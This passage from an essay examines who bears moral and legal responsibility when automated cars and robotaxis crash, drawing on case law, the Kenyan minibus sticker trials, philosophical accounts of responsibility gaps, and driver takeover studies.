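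Mint's *Tesla driver allegedly asleep with Full Self-Driving on* (2026) quotes the CHP's message to motorists, issued without waiting for the logs: "As the driver, YOU are responsible for your vehicle's actions!" That is too sweeping as moral philosophy, since a driver is not to blame for every failure of his car, however sudden. But it is close to right about this driver if his account is true. If he was asleep, he could not rescue anyone, so the duty of easy rescue did not apply to him at the moment of the crash, but he had still failed in his job of watching.

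If his account is false and he was awake, he seems more blameworthy, because he drove, or let the car drive, past flares, cones and flashing lights toward two people. A driver might claim he was asleep with the automation on because he thinks that sounds better than having been on his phone, so the logs are important for checking his account. A robotaxi rider who slept through the same crash would have done nothing wrong.

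### Passengers in ordinary cars

Courts long ago had to decide what a passenger should do about a bad driver. The question usually came up when an injured passenger sued, and the court had to judge whether he had been negligent too, either by keeping quiet about a danger he saw or by not bothering to look.

In *Brickell v. New York Central & Hudson River Railroad* (1890), which arose from a collision with a train at a crossing, New York's highest court held that a passenger who sits beside the driver and can see as well as he can has the same duty to look out for danger and avoid it if possible. The court contrasted this passenger with one who rides in an enclosed compartment, away from the driver, and has no opportunity to discover the danger or warn the driver. In the earlier case of *Little v. Hackett* (1886), a man was injured when a train hit his hired carriage. The US Supreme Court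 held that the driver's carelessness did not count against a passenger who had only told the driver where to go.

Under these cases, a passenger is answerable for his own carelessness but not automatically for the driver's. A court might find him careless if he had a good view of an obvious danger and time to speak up. Under the old rule, he could then lose his whole claim. Most American states now reduce a careless passenger's damages instead.

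These cases are a weaker precedent for automated vehicles than they seem. A passenger who fails to look after himself recovers less money for his own injuries. It does not follow that he owes anything to a pedestrian whom the driver hits, and under the no-rescue rule he normally would not. Still, the judges thought it reasonable to expect a passenger to speak up when he could see danger, and it would be strange if he had to do so to protect himself but had no moral reason to do so to protect someone else.

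A robotaxi rider's position is between those of the two passengers in *Brickell*. He can often see the road, and he has a button or a phone. But he has no driver beside him to warn, and some Zoox riders face backward.

### Stickers in Kenyan minibuses

The best evidence on whether passengers speak up about dangerous driving, and whether it helps, comes from matatus, the minibuses that carry much of Kenya's traffic between towns. For *Heckle and Chide*, Habyarimana and Jack (2009) put stickers inside matatus urging passengers to complain about dangerous driving. Some of the stickers had gruesome pictures of injuries.

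They begin with a model of why passengers keep quiet. Take two passengers, and let *c* be the cost to either of speaking up, mostly embarrassment or abuse from the driver. Each gains δ in safety if one of them complains and a larger amount, Δ, if both do. A passenger who complains alone ends up with δ − *c*, while the silent one gets δ for free. If both complain, each gets Δ − *c*. If neither does, each gets nothing. What happens depends on the size of *c*:

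- If *c* is greater than both δ and Δ − δ, each does better by staying silent whatever the other does, even though both might be better off if both spoke.
- If *c* is greater than δ but less than Δ − δ, each will speak if he expects the other to, and otherwise neither will.
- If *c* is less than both, both speak.

The stickers were meant to lower *c* by making complaining feel normal, and to give passengers some reason to expect others to join in.

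The first trial had 2,276 matatus. Those with odd-numbered license plates were to get five stickers, and those with even-numbered plates none. A weekly lottery for drivers who kept the stickers up paid up to 5,000 shillings, about a week's wages. Four insurance companies, which did not know about the stickers at the time, supplied the claims data. Some drivers refused the stickers and others got them despite being assigned none, so the main comparison is between the groups as assigned.

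Over the study, the yearly rate of claims rose by 3.17 percentage points among vehicles assigned no stickers and fell by a little over one point among the rest. Habyarimana and Jack estimate that the stickers cut the rate by 4.47 points, to 44 percent below what it would otherwise have been. Claims involving an injury or death were about half of what they expected. The effect is large, but most of it comes from the rise in the group without stickers, so the estimate depends on whether the other group would otherwise have seen the same rise.

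A second trial found a smaller effect. J-PAL's *Encouraging Behavioral Change to Improve Road Safety in Kenya* describes how researchers recruited 11,737 matatus between 2011 and 2013 and assigned each one of four kinds of stickers, a placebo sticker that read "Travel Well", or no sticker. On average, stickers reduced claims by 1.7 percentage points from a rate of 6.86 percent, or about a quarter. Stickers that encouraged passengers to act together reduced claims by 2.2 points, while text without pictures had little effect.

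Even an estimate of a quarter may be too high. *Georgetown University Initiative on Innovation, Development, and Evaluation* (2018), a review by the charity evaluator GiveWell, notes that the vehicles with stickers had had more accidents than the others before the second trial began. If that was bad luck, their record would have improved anyway. Only about 20 percent of vehicles still had all their stickers after six months. GiveWell considered the evidence from the two trials reasonably strong, but its best guess of the effect was lower than either estimate.

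It is also unclear how the stickers worked. In the first trial, drivers of vehicles with stickers reported more complaints. In the second, J-PAL reports no significant effect on what passengers did, although complaints are hard to measure well because passengers have less to complain about when the driver drives safely. Habyarimana and Jack had suggested that the threat of complaints might be enough. A driver who expects his passengers to shout at him may slow down before anyone complains.

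A matatu driver can be embarrassed, wants to avoid a row with a dozen people behind him, and has his own safety to consider. He also responds to money. In *Safer Driving for a Price*, a trial in 203 Kenyan minibuses, drivers who could earn rewards for safe driving cut their speeding by 29 percent, although the improvement soon faded. None of these pressures works on the software in a driverless car. If Slade had shouted at his car on the freeway, it would have made no difference unless somebody at the company was listening.

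A rider with a working stop button, on the other hand, doesn't have to persuade anyone. He doesn't need other passengers to back him up, because one press does as much as five. In the Kenyan model, Δ is no larger than δ, and *c* is close to zero. He may still be tempted to leave it to someone else. If two strangers share a robotaxi and both see trouble, each would rather the other pressed the button and took the blame for a false alarm, and they may lose several seconds waiting to see who does. Singer's point that other people's presence doesn't weaken the duty is useful here.

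A bus sticker scheme in Zambia is the closer comparison for vehicles in which riders can only call. Road-safety officials there first tried a sticker with a toll-free number. A passenger would call the agency, which would call the bus owner, who would call the driver. Phiri, Prescott and colleagues explain the worry in *Impact of passenger engagement through road safety bus stickers* (2018): the owner might not answer, and the passenger would still be on a dangerous bus while the message was passed along. The agency therefore designed new stickers that told passengers to speak to the driver directly. The paper is a plan for a trial and has no results, but its reasoning is sound and counts against giving riders only a call button.

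### Whether a stop button makes the rider liable

The moral argument is that a rider with a stop button has a duty to stop an unsafe vehicle because the button lets him prevent harm that he otherwise could not. William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, worries that the button could also unintentionally make the rider a driver legally. In Gazetteer SF's *Robotaxis promise safety, but legal experts warn of liability risks*, he argues that a panic button, or a feature for ending the ride early, gives riders a degree of control over the vehicle. State laws differ, and he thinks surprisingly little control can be enough to make someone a driver.

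Widen's main example is a drunk rider whose robotaxi kills someone. California's vehicle code defines the operator of an autonomous vehicle as the person in the driver's seat or, if there is none, whoever "causes the autonomous technology to engage." The drunk-driving law applies to people who "drive a vehicle." Widen thinks that a charge such as DUI manslaughter could depend on how a court interprets these words. Waymo told Gazetteer SF that it would accept whatever liability the law imposed on it, and that passengers would not take on responsibility for injuries its vehicles cause. That is reassuring about compensation, but Waymo cannot prevent a prosecutor from charging a rider or take on the rider's sentence after a conviction.

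The article includes no case of a court holding a robotaxi rider liable in this way, and *Little v. Hackett* suggests one argument against such liability. Pressing "Pull over" is a lot like telling a cab driver to let you out at the corner, and the Supreme Court did not think that giving a driver directions made a passenger responsible for the driving. But the decision does not bind state courts today, and it concerned civil damages, so a rider facing a criminal charge could not count on it.

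*Human Masters/Robot Servants* (Widen and Wolf, 2025) discusses liability that can arise from the "mere capability to control" a highly automated vehicle, even when the occupant is not at fault. This is very different from the moral duty of easy rescue, which applies to someone who notices a danger and can probably prevent the harm with little sacrifice. Liability for mere capability could fall on someone asleep in the back seat. A sober rider who sees the danger and decides not to press the stop button, however, may owe the victims nothing under the common law's no-rescue rule. One can consistently believe that riders ought to use the button and that the law should never treat them as drivers just because they have one.

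Philip Koopman, who studies automated vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, seems to hold something like this view about drunk riders. He told Gazetteer SF that a drunk rider "should have no culpability at all." He and Widen want lawmakers to place liability explicitly on the companies unless the passenger was reckless or negligent. Widen and Wolf propose federal protection, modeled on the Graves Amendment, for owners who ride in their own cars. That amendment shields car rental companies from liability for crashes their customers cause.

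The practical objection to rider liability is that it would deter people from riding or from pressing the stop button, depending on the rule. If having the button is enough to make a rider liable, he gains nothing by leaving it alone, and the only way to avoid liability is not to ride. Some people who decide not to ride will be drunk and will drive themselves home. If pressing the button makes a rider liable, he will hesitate when hesitation is most dangerous. Companies would also have a reason to remove the button. Nobody can say how large these effects would be. Most riders have probably never read a vehicle code, but one well-publicized prosecution could quickly make the rule widely known.

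The exception for negligent passengers is harder to get right. A rider who pulls an emergency lever as a joke and causes a pile-up should be held responsible. But if a court also treated ignoring a stop button as negligence, riders would have a reason to press it whenever the car did anything odd, and some of those stops would be in moving traffic.

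## The view that users, makers and operators share responsibility

Some philosophers think a rider is neither a driver nor a bystander, though asking whether he should have braked or pressed a button can suggest that he must be one or the other. A passer-by who sees a child drowning in a pond had no part in putting the child there, but the rider ordered the car and told it where to go. Unlike a driver, he did not choose the lane or speed, which the software set, and the company behind the software can change overnight how the car drives. If several people influenced a crash in different ways, each might be responsible for his own part in it.

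### Responsibility gaps

This view developed largely in reply to a worry that nobody would answer for such a crash. Andreas Matthias wrote in 2004 about "responsibility gaps" that arise when machines learn, and Robert Sparrow made a similar argument in 2007 about weapons that choose their own targets. Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, condense the argument roughly as follows:

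1. A self-learning, autonomous system cannot be morally responsible for what it does.
2. In some situations, it would also be unjust to hold any programmer, user or owner responsible.
3. So such a system can do harm for which nobody is a fitting target of blame.

The second step relies on the control condition. The programmers could not predict what the machine would learn to do, and the user could not steer it. Blaming either seems as unfair as blaming a careful driver when a wheel comes off her well-maintained car.

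Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, rejects this step for most current automated cars and military robots. He points out that unpredictability alone does not excuse anyone. If you switch on a dangerous machine knowing that it runs on a randomizing algorithm, you can be to blame for the damage even though you could not control it. There would be a responsibility gap only if the machine acted independently of any human, and he thinks automated cars do not.

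### The car as a subordinate

Nyholm grants that the car is a fairly sophisticated agent. It pursues a goal using a model of its surroundings, follows traffic rules, and defers to people who can stop it or rewrite its software. But it cannot understand criticism of its driving or defend what it did. He compares it in these respects to a small child.

Nyholm thinks an automated car, because it never picks its own destination, is always like a child whose parent tells her to rake the leaves and watches to see that she does it properly. The parent and child are working together, even though the child does most of the raking. If she were playing with her toys while the parent watched, she would be doing something of her own.

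To show who answers for work of this kind, he imagines an adult and a child robbing a bank. The child holds the gun and does most of the work, but the robbery was the adult's idea, and the adult supervises and would give orders if necessary. We would hold the adult responsible. Nyholm applies the same reasoning to two kinds of automated driving, each modeled on a crash in 2016:

- **The user supervises.** A Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck, killing the man in the Tesla, and the company said that the customer is "always in control and responsible." If the person in the car is supervising and would take over when needed, Nyholm agrees that he is the responsible party.
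- **The company supervises.** A Google test car hit a bus, and Google admitted, "We clearly bear some responsibility." If the makers monitor the car and keep updating it until it drives as they want, Nyholm holds them mainly responsible.

The driver who said he was asleep near Fairfield was not supervising the vehicle. Nyholm can still hold him responsible, because Nyholm thinks responsibility comes from ownership and people's roles as well as from supervision, and this driver had abandoned his role.

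The bank robbery example makes starting a joint activity seem more important than it usually is. The adult is to blame for starting the robbery, however well he supervised, because he planned a crime. A rider who wants a lift to the supermarket has started something harmless. If the child with the rake hurts a neighbor, we might blame the parent for not watching her, but hardly for wanting the leaves raked. Choosing the destination should therefore add very little responsibility, and most of the responsibility should go to whoever supervises the driving or decides how the car drives.

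Identifying that person is harder when the traveler doesn't work for the company. Nyholm says that the traveler then sets the end and the company determines the means. He does not try to settle how they should divide the responsibility, but suggests five questions to ask. For a supervising driver, most of the answers point to the driver. For a robotaxi they are more mixed:

- *Who supervises and controls the car?* The operator, through remote support.
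- *Who can start it, take over or stop it?* The rider can start the trip and request a stop, and the operator's staff may be able to direct the car from a distance.
- *Whose preferences about driving style does it follow?* Mostly those of the company that wrote the software.
- *Who is better placed to observe how it behaves on the road?* Sometimes the rider, who may be the only person present.
- *Who understands, at least in outline, how it works?* The company.

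The company also owns or manages the car, and the rider is a customer. Together, the answers imply that the company bears most of the responsibility, but the rider bears some if he can see the danger and request a stop.

Supervision is also a matter of degree. A company that reviews last month's driving and updates its cars' software supervises them in a much weaker sense than an employee watching one of them approach a row of cones. Nyholm's argument supports holding the company responsible in both cases, though for different failures. Its engineers may have left a known fault in the software, or the employee may have missed something in front of him.

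### When the shares do not add up

de Jong (2019), in *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies*, agrees that automated cars do not act independently of people. Her objection is that Nyholm's questions can point in different directions. One person might be able to stop the car, another to update it, and a third to see what it is doing, while the car drives according to the preferences of a fourth. Nyholm shows how to identify these people but not how to divide responsibility among them.

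De Jong also doubts that the traveler, the car and the programmers are all collaborating with each other. The traveler works with the car to get groceries, while the programmers work with it to provide a product. They have different goals and no common chain of command. She asks whether, if the car crashes halfway to the shop, we should blame the person who chose the shop or the people behind the navigation software.

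Her example is easier than she suggests, because choosing a shop is not a fault. Cases in which several people made small mistakes are harder. De Jong mentions the "problem of many hands", in which different groups may develop different parts of the software and outsiders may be unable to trace an error to anyone. *Find the Gap* adds that the people involved are seldom in roles where those harmed could call them to account. An injured pedestrian, for example, may never learn who tested the software or who was on duty at the time.

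De Jong worries that even if we identify everyone responsible, their small shares of blame may not add up to an amount that matches the harm. But blame does not have to be a fixed total divided among people. If two people deliberately push a boulder onto a road, each can be fully to blame for the crash. If five people each make a trivial and understandable mistake and someone dies, perhaps nobody deserves much blame, and the total may really be too small to match the harm.

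Victims may find that hard to accept. Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, argues that when something causes serious harm, people look for a culpable wrongdoer to punish. As robots do more, they will cause more harm, but they lack the mental capacities that blame requires. Their makers often won't deserve punishment either, because they neither intended the harm nor were reckless or grossly negligent. People will then want to punish somebody when nobody deserves it, which Danaher calls a "retribution gap."

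Danaher distinguishes this from the problem of who should pay. A legislature can make companies liable without proof of fault, or set up a fund for victims. Punishment is harder to arrange, because retributivists think only people who deserve it should be punished. He points to the aftermath of the 2008 financial crisis, when fining companies did not satisfy the many people who wanted individual bankers punished.

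One remedy would be to announce in advance that a company's senior managers will answer for whatever its robots do, as military commanders answer for their troops. Danaher argues that this could punish people unfairly, as many think happened to Tomoyuki Yamashita, a Japanese general whom the United States executed for crimes his troops committed after communications had broken down. He adds that it might discourage companies from developing safer cars and is hard to apply to loosely organized groups of developers. The last difficulty matters less for robotaxis, since a large company usually runs the fleet and could name a responsible manager.

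Danaher is concerned that the gap could lead to scapegoating and a loss of trust in the courts, but he does not say that society must close it by punishing someone. He concedes that if nobody deserves punishment, a retributivist has no reason to complain that nobody receives it. *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020) challenges the retributive intuitions themselves with a debunking argument, which tries to show that their source gives us no reason to think them true. Even if the argument succeeds, a grieving family will probably still want somebody to answer for the death, and they could easily blame an occupant who survived the crash.

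### Who pays when nobody had a duty to watch

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin think users may owe something even when they have no duty to intervene, because using a car means knowingly putting other people at some risk. They consider two ways to turn this into a financial responsibility.

In Scenario A, the user is responsible only for taking the general risk of using an automated car. Millions of other people take much the same risk, so all users share the cost of accidents through a tax or compulsory insurance, perhaps based partly on how far they travel. The scheme covers cars that are well maintained, up to date and free of tampering. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin hold that users should help to cover these costs because they take part in a practice that imposes them on others, and do not regard paying as an admission of wrongdoing.

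In Scenario B, the person using the car at the time of a crash is held responsible for it. Suppose a million people use automated cars, and 100 crashes a year each cause $500,000 of harm. Under Scenario A, each user pays $50 a year. Under Scenario B, 100 users owe $500,000 each and everyone else owes nothing, although all of them took the same kind of risk.

Insurance would make the schemes more alike in practice, since Scenario B users would buy cover and pay premiums. The schemes would still differ in whom the victim could hold to account, and anyone without enough insurance could be ruined.

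#### Two riders and one crash

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin reject Scenario B because it makes too much depend on moral luck, which occurs when how much blame a person deserves depends on something they could not control. Suppose two riders take identical robotaxis home and look out of the window all the way. One gets home safely, but the other's car hits a man who steps out from between two vans. Both riders behaved the same way, so it seems unfair to hold only one of them responsible for an injury.

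Scenario B resembles the way people judge ordinary drivers. Most drivers occasionally go a little too fast, and we treat this as a small mistake unless somebody gets hurt. Thomas Nagel defends this practice up to a point. If a careful driver kills a child who runs out from behind parked cars, Nagel thinks the driver will feel terrible but has no reason to blame himself. If he was driving carelessly and could have stopped in time at a lower speed, he has reason to blame himself severely. If no child had run out, the same carelessness would have given him only slight reason to blame himself.

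Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin reply that Nagel needs a sharp line between drivers who are entirely without fault and those who are not, and that no such line exists. Even a careful driver knowingly exposes others to some danger, and a person who takes an unnecessary trip may be slightly at fault for that alone. If the smallest fault allows luck to make an enormous difference to blame, every driver who kills someone is gravely blameworthy. They think this conclusion is absurd and that even Nagel would not accept it.

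A defender of moral luck could avoid this conclusion by saying that bad luck increases blame in proportion to the original fault. Bad luck would then add a lot of blame for someone who drove drunk and very little for someone who drove to the shops when he could have walked. But this version doesn't support Scenario B either. If taking a robotaxi home is no fault, there is no blame for bad luck to increase, and if it is a tiny fault, bad luck should increase the blame only slightly.

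Moral luck matters more for supervising drivers. *Driving with the Machine* (Story 2022) describes a ride with a former student, Charlie, who calls his Tesla's automated driving "Ego" and corrects it when it does something strange. Story thinks Charlie and Ego are driving together, so Charlie can be to blame for what Ego does even though he does not fully control it, just as a member of a team can share the blame for what a teammate does. Story applies this at least to crashes that would not have happened without the driver's negligence, and he accepts that designers may be better targets of blame in many other crashes. Charlie told him that he would feel mostly responsible for hitting someone even if he had been paying attention. That feeling doesn't show that Charlie would be to blame, though it may reflect well on him.

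#### Whether a robotaxi rider is a user

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin write about "owners/users" of automated cars, and their examples include sending the car off to park itself or using it to take the children to school. These examples fit an owner, who decides how often to use the car, keeps it maintained and could tamper with it. A robotaxi rider uses the car only as a train passenger uses a train. Walker Smith and Wansley point out in *Regulating Robotaxis* (2026) that the user of a shared service, such as a bus, train or taxi, is not its operator.

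The reasoning behind Scenario A can still apply to riders, because they benefit from the cars and their demand puts more cars on the road. The simplest way to collect their share would be to charge the operator by the mile and let it include the cost in fares. Riders would then help pay for injuries without having to insure themselves, much as bus passengers do.

Scenario B is even harder to defend for riders than for owners. If choosing to travel in a risky vehicle were enough to make someone responsible for a crash, a taxi passenger would have to pay when the driver hit a cyclist. In *Little v. Hackett*, the US Supreme Court refused to attribute a carriage driver's negligence to the passenger, and replacing the driver with software gives the passenger no more control. Texas has adopted a similar rule for robotaxis, making the operator rather than the passenger liable for crashes, according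 to LegalReader's *Texas Robotaxi Crash Liability Falls on Operator* (2025).

### A duty to speak up

A newer account gives riders a smaller role than drivers. Custers, Lahmann and Scott (2025) argue in *From liability gaps to liability overlaps* that developing, deploying and using a technology are overlapping activities in which many people have some influence but nobody has complete control. Someone may be responsible because they were at fault, could have prevented the harm, or benefit from the technology.

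Some proponents of shared responsibility distinguish noticing a problem from solving it, and argue that a person can have a duty to tell others about a danger he does not know how to fix. This reasoning could apply to a rider who sees his car heading into a construction zone and can call remote support.

One of their legal proposals is much harsher and would presume each party involved liable unless it could prove that it had no duty of care. A company could use its logs and lawyers to do this, but a rider would have only his memory of a few seconds and would probably have to ask the company for its records. If lawmakers adopted the idea, they should exempt riders from the presumption and require the victim to show that a rider had noticed the danger and could have acted.

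### The moral crumple zone

Sharing responsibility can also go wrong in practice because people blame whoever was closest to the machine. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the title's term for people who are blamed for a failure over which they had limited control. She compares them to the part of a car that crumples to protect its occupants in a crash, because they protect the technology's reputation at their own expense.

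At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off pumps that should have helped cool the reactor. Early news coverage blamed human error, but the control room did not directly show the level of cooling water. The operators had to infer it from another tank, which misleadingly stayed full. Managers had also ignored recurring trouble with the filters.

Similarly, American news reports on the crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people in 2009, focused on how badly the pilots reacted after ice blocked the airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. Airbus already knew that ice could block these sensors and had begun to replace them, but this plane still had the old ones.

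Elish's main automotive example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The software failed to recognize the pedestrian correctly, and the car's built-in emergency braking was off in self-driving mode. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Police later said that the driver had been streaming a television show. If so, the driver was also at fault, because her job was to watch the road. But someone who deserves some blame can still be a crumple zone if others use that person's mistake to avoid responsibility for their own.

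Operators are not always blamed. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, massively overdosed patients in six known accidents during the 1980s. Its operators could not see that anything had gone wrong, and the accidents became public only after months of inquiry had traced the fault to the manufacturer. The press blamed the computer. Elish concludes that crumple zones are more likely after a sudden, highly publicized accident in which the person nearby could see that something was wrong.

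A robotaxi crash can easily meet these conditions, especially if there is video of the rider looking straight at the danger. But Elish writes mostly about operators, and a rider has no job to perform. The nearest operator may be a remote support worker who was dealing with several other cars and did not reach this one in time. The company could discipline that worker and say it had dealt with the problem. Elish adds that other road users can also become moral crumple zones. Google's test cars were often hit from behind, and the human drivers were blamed in reports, though the cars may have been driving in ways those drivers did not expect.

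This is a practical objection to sharing responsibility. Nyholm could still be right about who ought to bear it, but people could misuse his questions. If they ask who could have stopped the car and who was best placed to see the danger, the answer will often be the person on board, whereas finding out who wrote the software or decided how many support staff to hire takes an investigation.

### A road worker in a closed lane

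Suppose a robotaxi drives between cones into a closed lane and breaks a road worker's leg. The rider saw the cones ten seconds earlier and had a stop button within reach, but kept reading his messages. The car had sent an automatic request for help to remote support, but nobody answered. One company runs the fleet and another wrote the driving software. None of the writers above discusses this exact case, so the table applies their principles to it.

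| Account | Rider | Operator | Maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collaboration | A small part at most, for not using the control he had | A large part, as supervisor of the trip | A large part, for how the car drives |
| Retribution gap | Punishment only if he was at least grossly negligent | Punishment only if it was at least grossly negligent | No punishment if it could not have foreseen the fault |
| Scenario A | No special charge for this crash, but perhaps a share of the general cost through his fare | A contribution to the tax or insurance | Limited liability |
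| Scenario B | The cost of the injury, if he counts as the user | The cost instead, if it counts as the user | Limited liability |
| Liability overlaps | Partial responsibility for not raising the alarm | Responsibility for not preventing the injury | Responsibility for leaving out safeguards it could have built in |

The accounts differ most over the rider's silence. In both of Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin's scenarios, he would owe the same as a rider who was asleep, because costs are divided regardless of what anyone noticed. Under the collaboration and overlap accounts, it matters that he saw the cones and could have done something. This seems right as a judgment about him, since he ignored an easy chance to protect someone, but his silence is a poor reason to make him pay for the leg injury.

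Under Nyholm's account, the unanswered request is central to the operator's responsibility because remote support was supposed to be supervising. Danaher would also ask why nobody answered. If the network suddenly failed, there might be nobody who deserves punishment. If the operator had put one employee in charge of more cars than he could handle, and requests had gone unanswered before, its managers may have been grossly negligent.

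The maker's responsibility depends on what it knew. Suppose its cars had entered closed lanes seven times the week before and it had let them keep driving. It could not then call the fault unforeseeable, so there might be no retribution gap. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin would also withdraw the protection they give makers, as they do in the case of the Ford Pinto. They say Ford knew the car had major safety defects but sold it anyway because fixing them seemed too expensive.

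De Jong would point out that these accounts leave open how large each party's share of responsibility is. The rider's responsibility can be judged without an exact fraction. His failure to press the button does not excuse the software's maker for the car entering the lane or the operator for leaving a request unanswered, so neither company should owe the road worker less because of it. How much blame he deserves also depends on what pressing the button would have done. If the car could not have stopped within ten seconds, he is to blame for not trying, but not for the worker's broken leg.

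## Whether occupants can notice danger in time and whether stopping helps

The rider in that example had ten seconds, which should be enough for someone watching the road to press a button. Much of the disagreement about the duties of people in automated vehicles depends on the factual question of whether they get that long and use the time well. Most of the evidence is about drivers, who usually react within a few seconds when the car alerts them but can take much longer when it goes wrong without warning.

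### When the car asks the driver to take over

Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on the takeovers that Level 3 cars request. They measure takeover time from the request to the driver's first deliberate input, such as pressing the brake pedal more than 10 percent of the way down. The average was 2.72 seconds in one analysis they cite, of 520 cases, and 1.14 seconds in another, of 1,143 takeovers in cars from four manufacturers.

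Response times vary widely around these averages. In the 520 cases, the mean for individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Most drivers respond quickly, but a minority take far longer, so a car that allowed only the average time would give many people too little. Drivers tend to respond faster when the situation is urgent and more slowly when they have been doing something mentally demanding. Times measured in real cars can also differ substantially from those in simulators, where most of this research takes place.

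Whether a driver takes over in time depends partly on abilities that people do not choose. *Highly automated driving*, an experiment on Level 3 takeovers, found that working memory was the main factor in whether a driver avoided a collision, followed by hand-eye coordination and driving experience. Two equally conscientious drivers can therefore have different outcomes, which is a reason not to infer carelessness from a crash.

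An alert can also come too late to be useful. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* tested two real vehicles in situations their lane-keeping could not handle. On average, one requested a takeover 0.56 seconds before leaving its lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before. Hardly anyone could respond in half a second, so a driver in either car would have to notice the problem without the alert.

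### When the car gives no warning

In a silent failure, the automation can no longer handle the road, but the car gives no alert and the display still shows the system as active. A supervising driver is there largely to catch such failures.

*Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* (Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in a driving simulator in Munich. Twenty-two people made the same 25-minute city commute five times, a day or two apart, using a Level 2 system that handled everything correctly. Before each drive, the experimenter reminded them to monitor the system and the road. Cameras tracked their eyes, and the car warned them if they looked away for more than five seconds at a time, or for ten seconds in total within half a minute.

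About 19 minutes into the last drive, the car approached a construction barricade in its lane, with a 10 km/h speed limit sign 50 metres before it. The system did not respond to either. A driver who reached the sign at 30 km/h had about 5.8 seconds before he hit the barricade.

Nineteen of the 22 drivers did nothing until they had passed the sign. A driver might reasonably wait a moment to see whether the car will brake, but eight of them came within 1.5 seconds of a collision, which Nkusi and colleagues count as critical, and two drivers hit the barricade. They were travelling at city speed, and the system monitored where they looked. It was also their last session, and Nkusi and colleagues suggest some may have been expecting something unusual, so drivers on an ordinary commute might do worse.

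A second group of 23 drivers made the same trips, except that five times per drive the system reached a limit and asked them to take over with four seconds' notice. Nkusi and colleagues conclude that these interruptions kept drivers more attentive and improved their response to the silent failure. This is plausible, but existing differences between the groups may explain some of the effect. The researchers did not assign people to the groups at random and ran the studies months apart, and the second group trusted the system less even before its first drive.

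If the conclusion is right, drivers will supervise a car that seldom needs help less well than one that often needs it. This partly excuses a driver who misses a rare failure, because after months of faultless driving he has come to expect that nothing will happen. It doesn't excuse him completely, since he can take precautions against his own inattention.

Keeping both hands on the wheel seems to be a good precaution. In *Do Hands-On or Hands-Off Drivers Perform Better During a Level-2 Silent Failure?* (2025), Hussain, Large and Harvey found that drivers with their hands on the wheel took an average of 3.7 seconds to start steering after the failure, compared with 8.5 seconds for those with their hands off. Every hands-on driver acted before the car drifted out of its lane. At 70 miles an hour, a car travels about 116 metres in 3.7 seconds and about 266 metres in 8.5. Because a driver can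 choose where to put his hands, though not how fast he reacts, the control condition allows us to blame him for that choice. He is less to blame if the carmaker told him he could take his hands off the wheel.

Drivers also seem to become less careful with practice. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* describes a four-week trial in which 29 people used a Level 2 system called Pilot Assist on real roads. In the last two weeks, they were more likely to be distracted or to have both hands off the wheel when the system was on than when they drove manually. The pattern differed between the three groups, and one group was inattentive from the start. But these cars had 2017 technology, and newer systems monitor drivers more closely.

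People may not realise that their attention has slipped. *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* (Downes, 2025) reports on an experiment at Macquarie University in Australia in which drivers using automation recognised hazards more slowly than people who were driving, but overestimated how aware and ready they were. So a driver who says after a crash that he was paying attention may be sincere but wrong. In Scimex's *Vehicle automation can leave drivers “out of the loop” and at risk*, Ben Morrison, who worked on the experiment, compares drivers with airline pilots. Pilots sometimes have several minutes to diagnose a problem and override the autopilot, and they retrain whenever they get a new system, whereas drivers have only seconds and are not required to retrain.

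This evidence supports only part of Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin's educated guess. Attention does seem to decline, but 20 of the 22 drivers in Munich still avoided the barricade, some only narrowly. Supervision therefore still prevents crashes in Level 2 cars, so requiring it is fair by Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin's own test. By the same test, it is unfair to blame drivers who had no time to react, though people often do.

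### A passenger beside the driver

A second person in the car might notice what the driver misses. *Two For The Road*, by Large, Harvey and colleagues, describes a University of Nottingham study of this for the RAC Foundation, a British motoring research charity. The researchers put 18 pairs of friends, partners and colleagues in a simulated Level 3 car, with one person as the driver and the other in the front passenger seat. One pair dropped out with simulator sickness. The other 17 made three trips, on which the car drove itself along the motorway and the driver had to take over in time to leave at the right exit. On the third trip, heavy rain affected the sensors, and the car prompted the driver to take over early.

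Some passengers helped by keeping drivers awake, giving directions and talking about what other vehicles were doing. When one driver suggested taking a nap, his passenger told him no. Even ordinary conversation was often useful, since both people faced forward and kept glancing at the road. During the unexpected takeover in the rain, the pairs talked mostly about lanes and how far they were from their exit, which a driver needs to know when he has just looked up from his phone.

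Having a passenger made drivers even less attentive. Another driver asked whether he could sleep, and his passenger said yes, because he didn't need to drive. Pairs watched videos, played cards and played chess on their phones. On the first trip, five of the 17 drivers missed their exit, two because they asked for control too late and three because they were too absorbed to ask. One pair that missed it had been looking up at the road between chess moves, but these glances were evidently not enough to keep track of where they were.

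Even the drivers who took over on time had trouble controlling the car. They held their lane for about three seconds, but some then drifted up to 1.5 metres from its centre. A drift of 0.85 metres was enough to put the edge of the car over the line. On the first trip, every driver pressed the accelerator first, which may have been sensible on a motorway but would be a dangerous reflex in front of a barricade. According to RAC Foundation's *How will drivers and passengers interact in future automated vehicles?* (2024), the researchers thought some drivers exaggerated their inputs to show their passengers that they were now in control.

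The RAC Foundation announced the results under the headline that a passenger "could improve safety". The study can't establish that, because no driver in it travelled alone. The researchers had tested solo drivers in earlier studies, but comparing different people on different trips is a weak way to measure a passenger's effect. People who miss an exit might also still notice a danger. A pair playing chess, for example, might look up if the car hit a row of cones. *How Will Drivers and Passengers Interact in Future Automated Vehicles?* (Large, Harvey and Burnett, 2024) gives the fairest conclusion in its foreword, where the foundation's director, Steve Gooding, calls the passenger potentially a bit of both, a blessing and a curse. He adds that technology meant to eliminate human error should not leave people with the split-second decisions that are too difficult for it.

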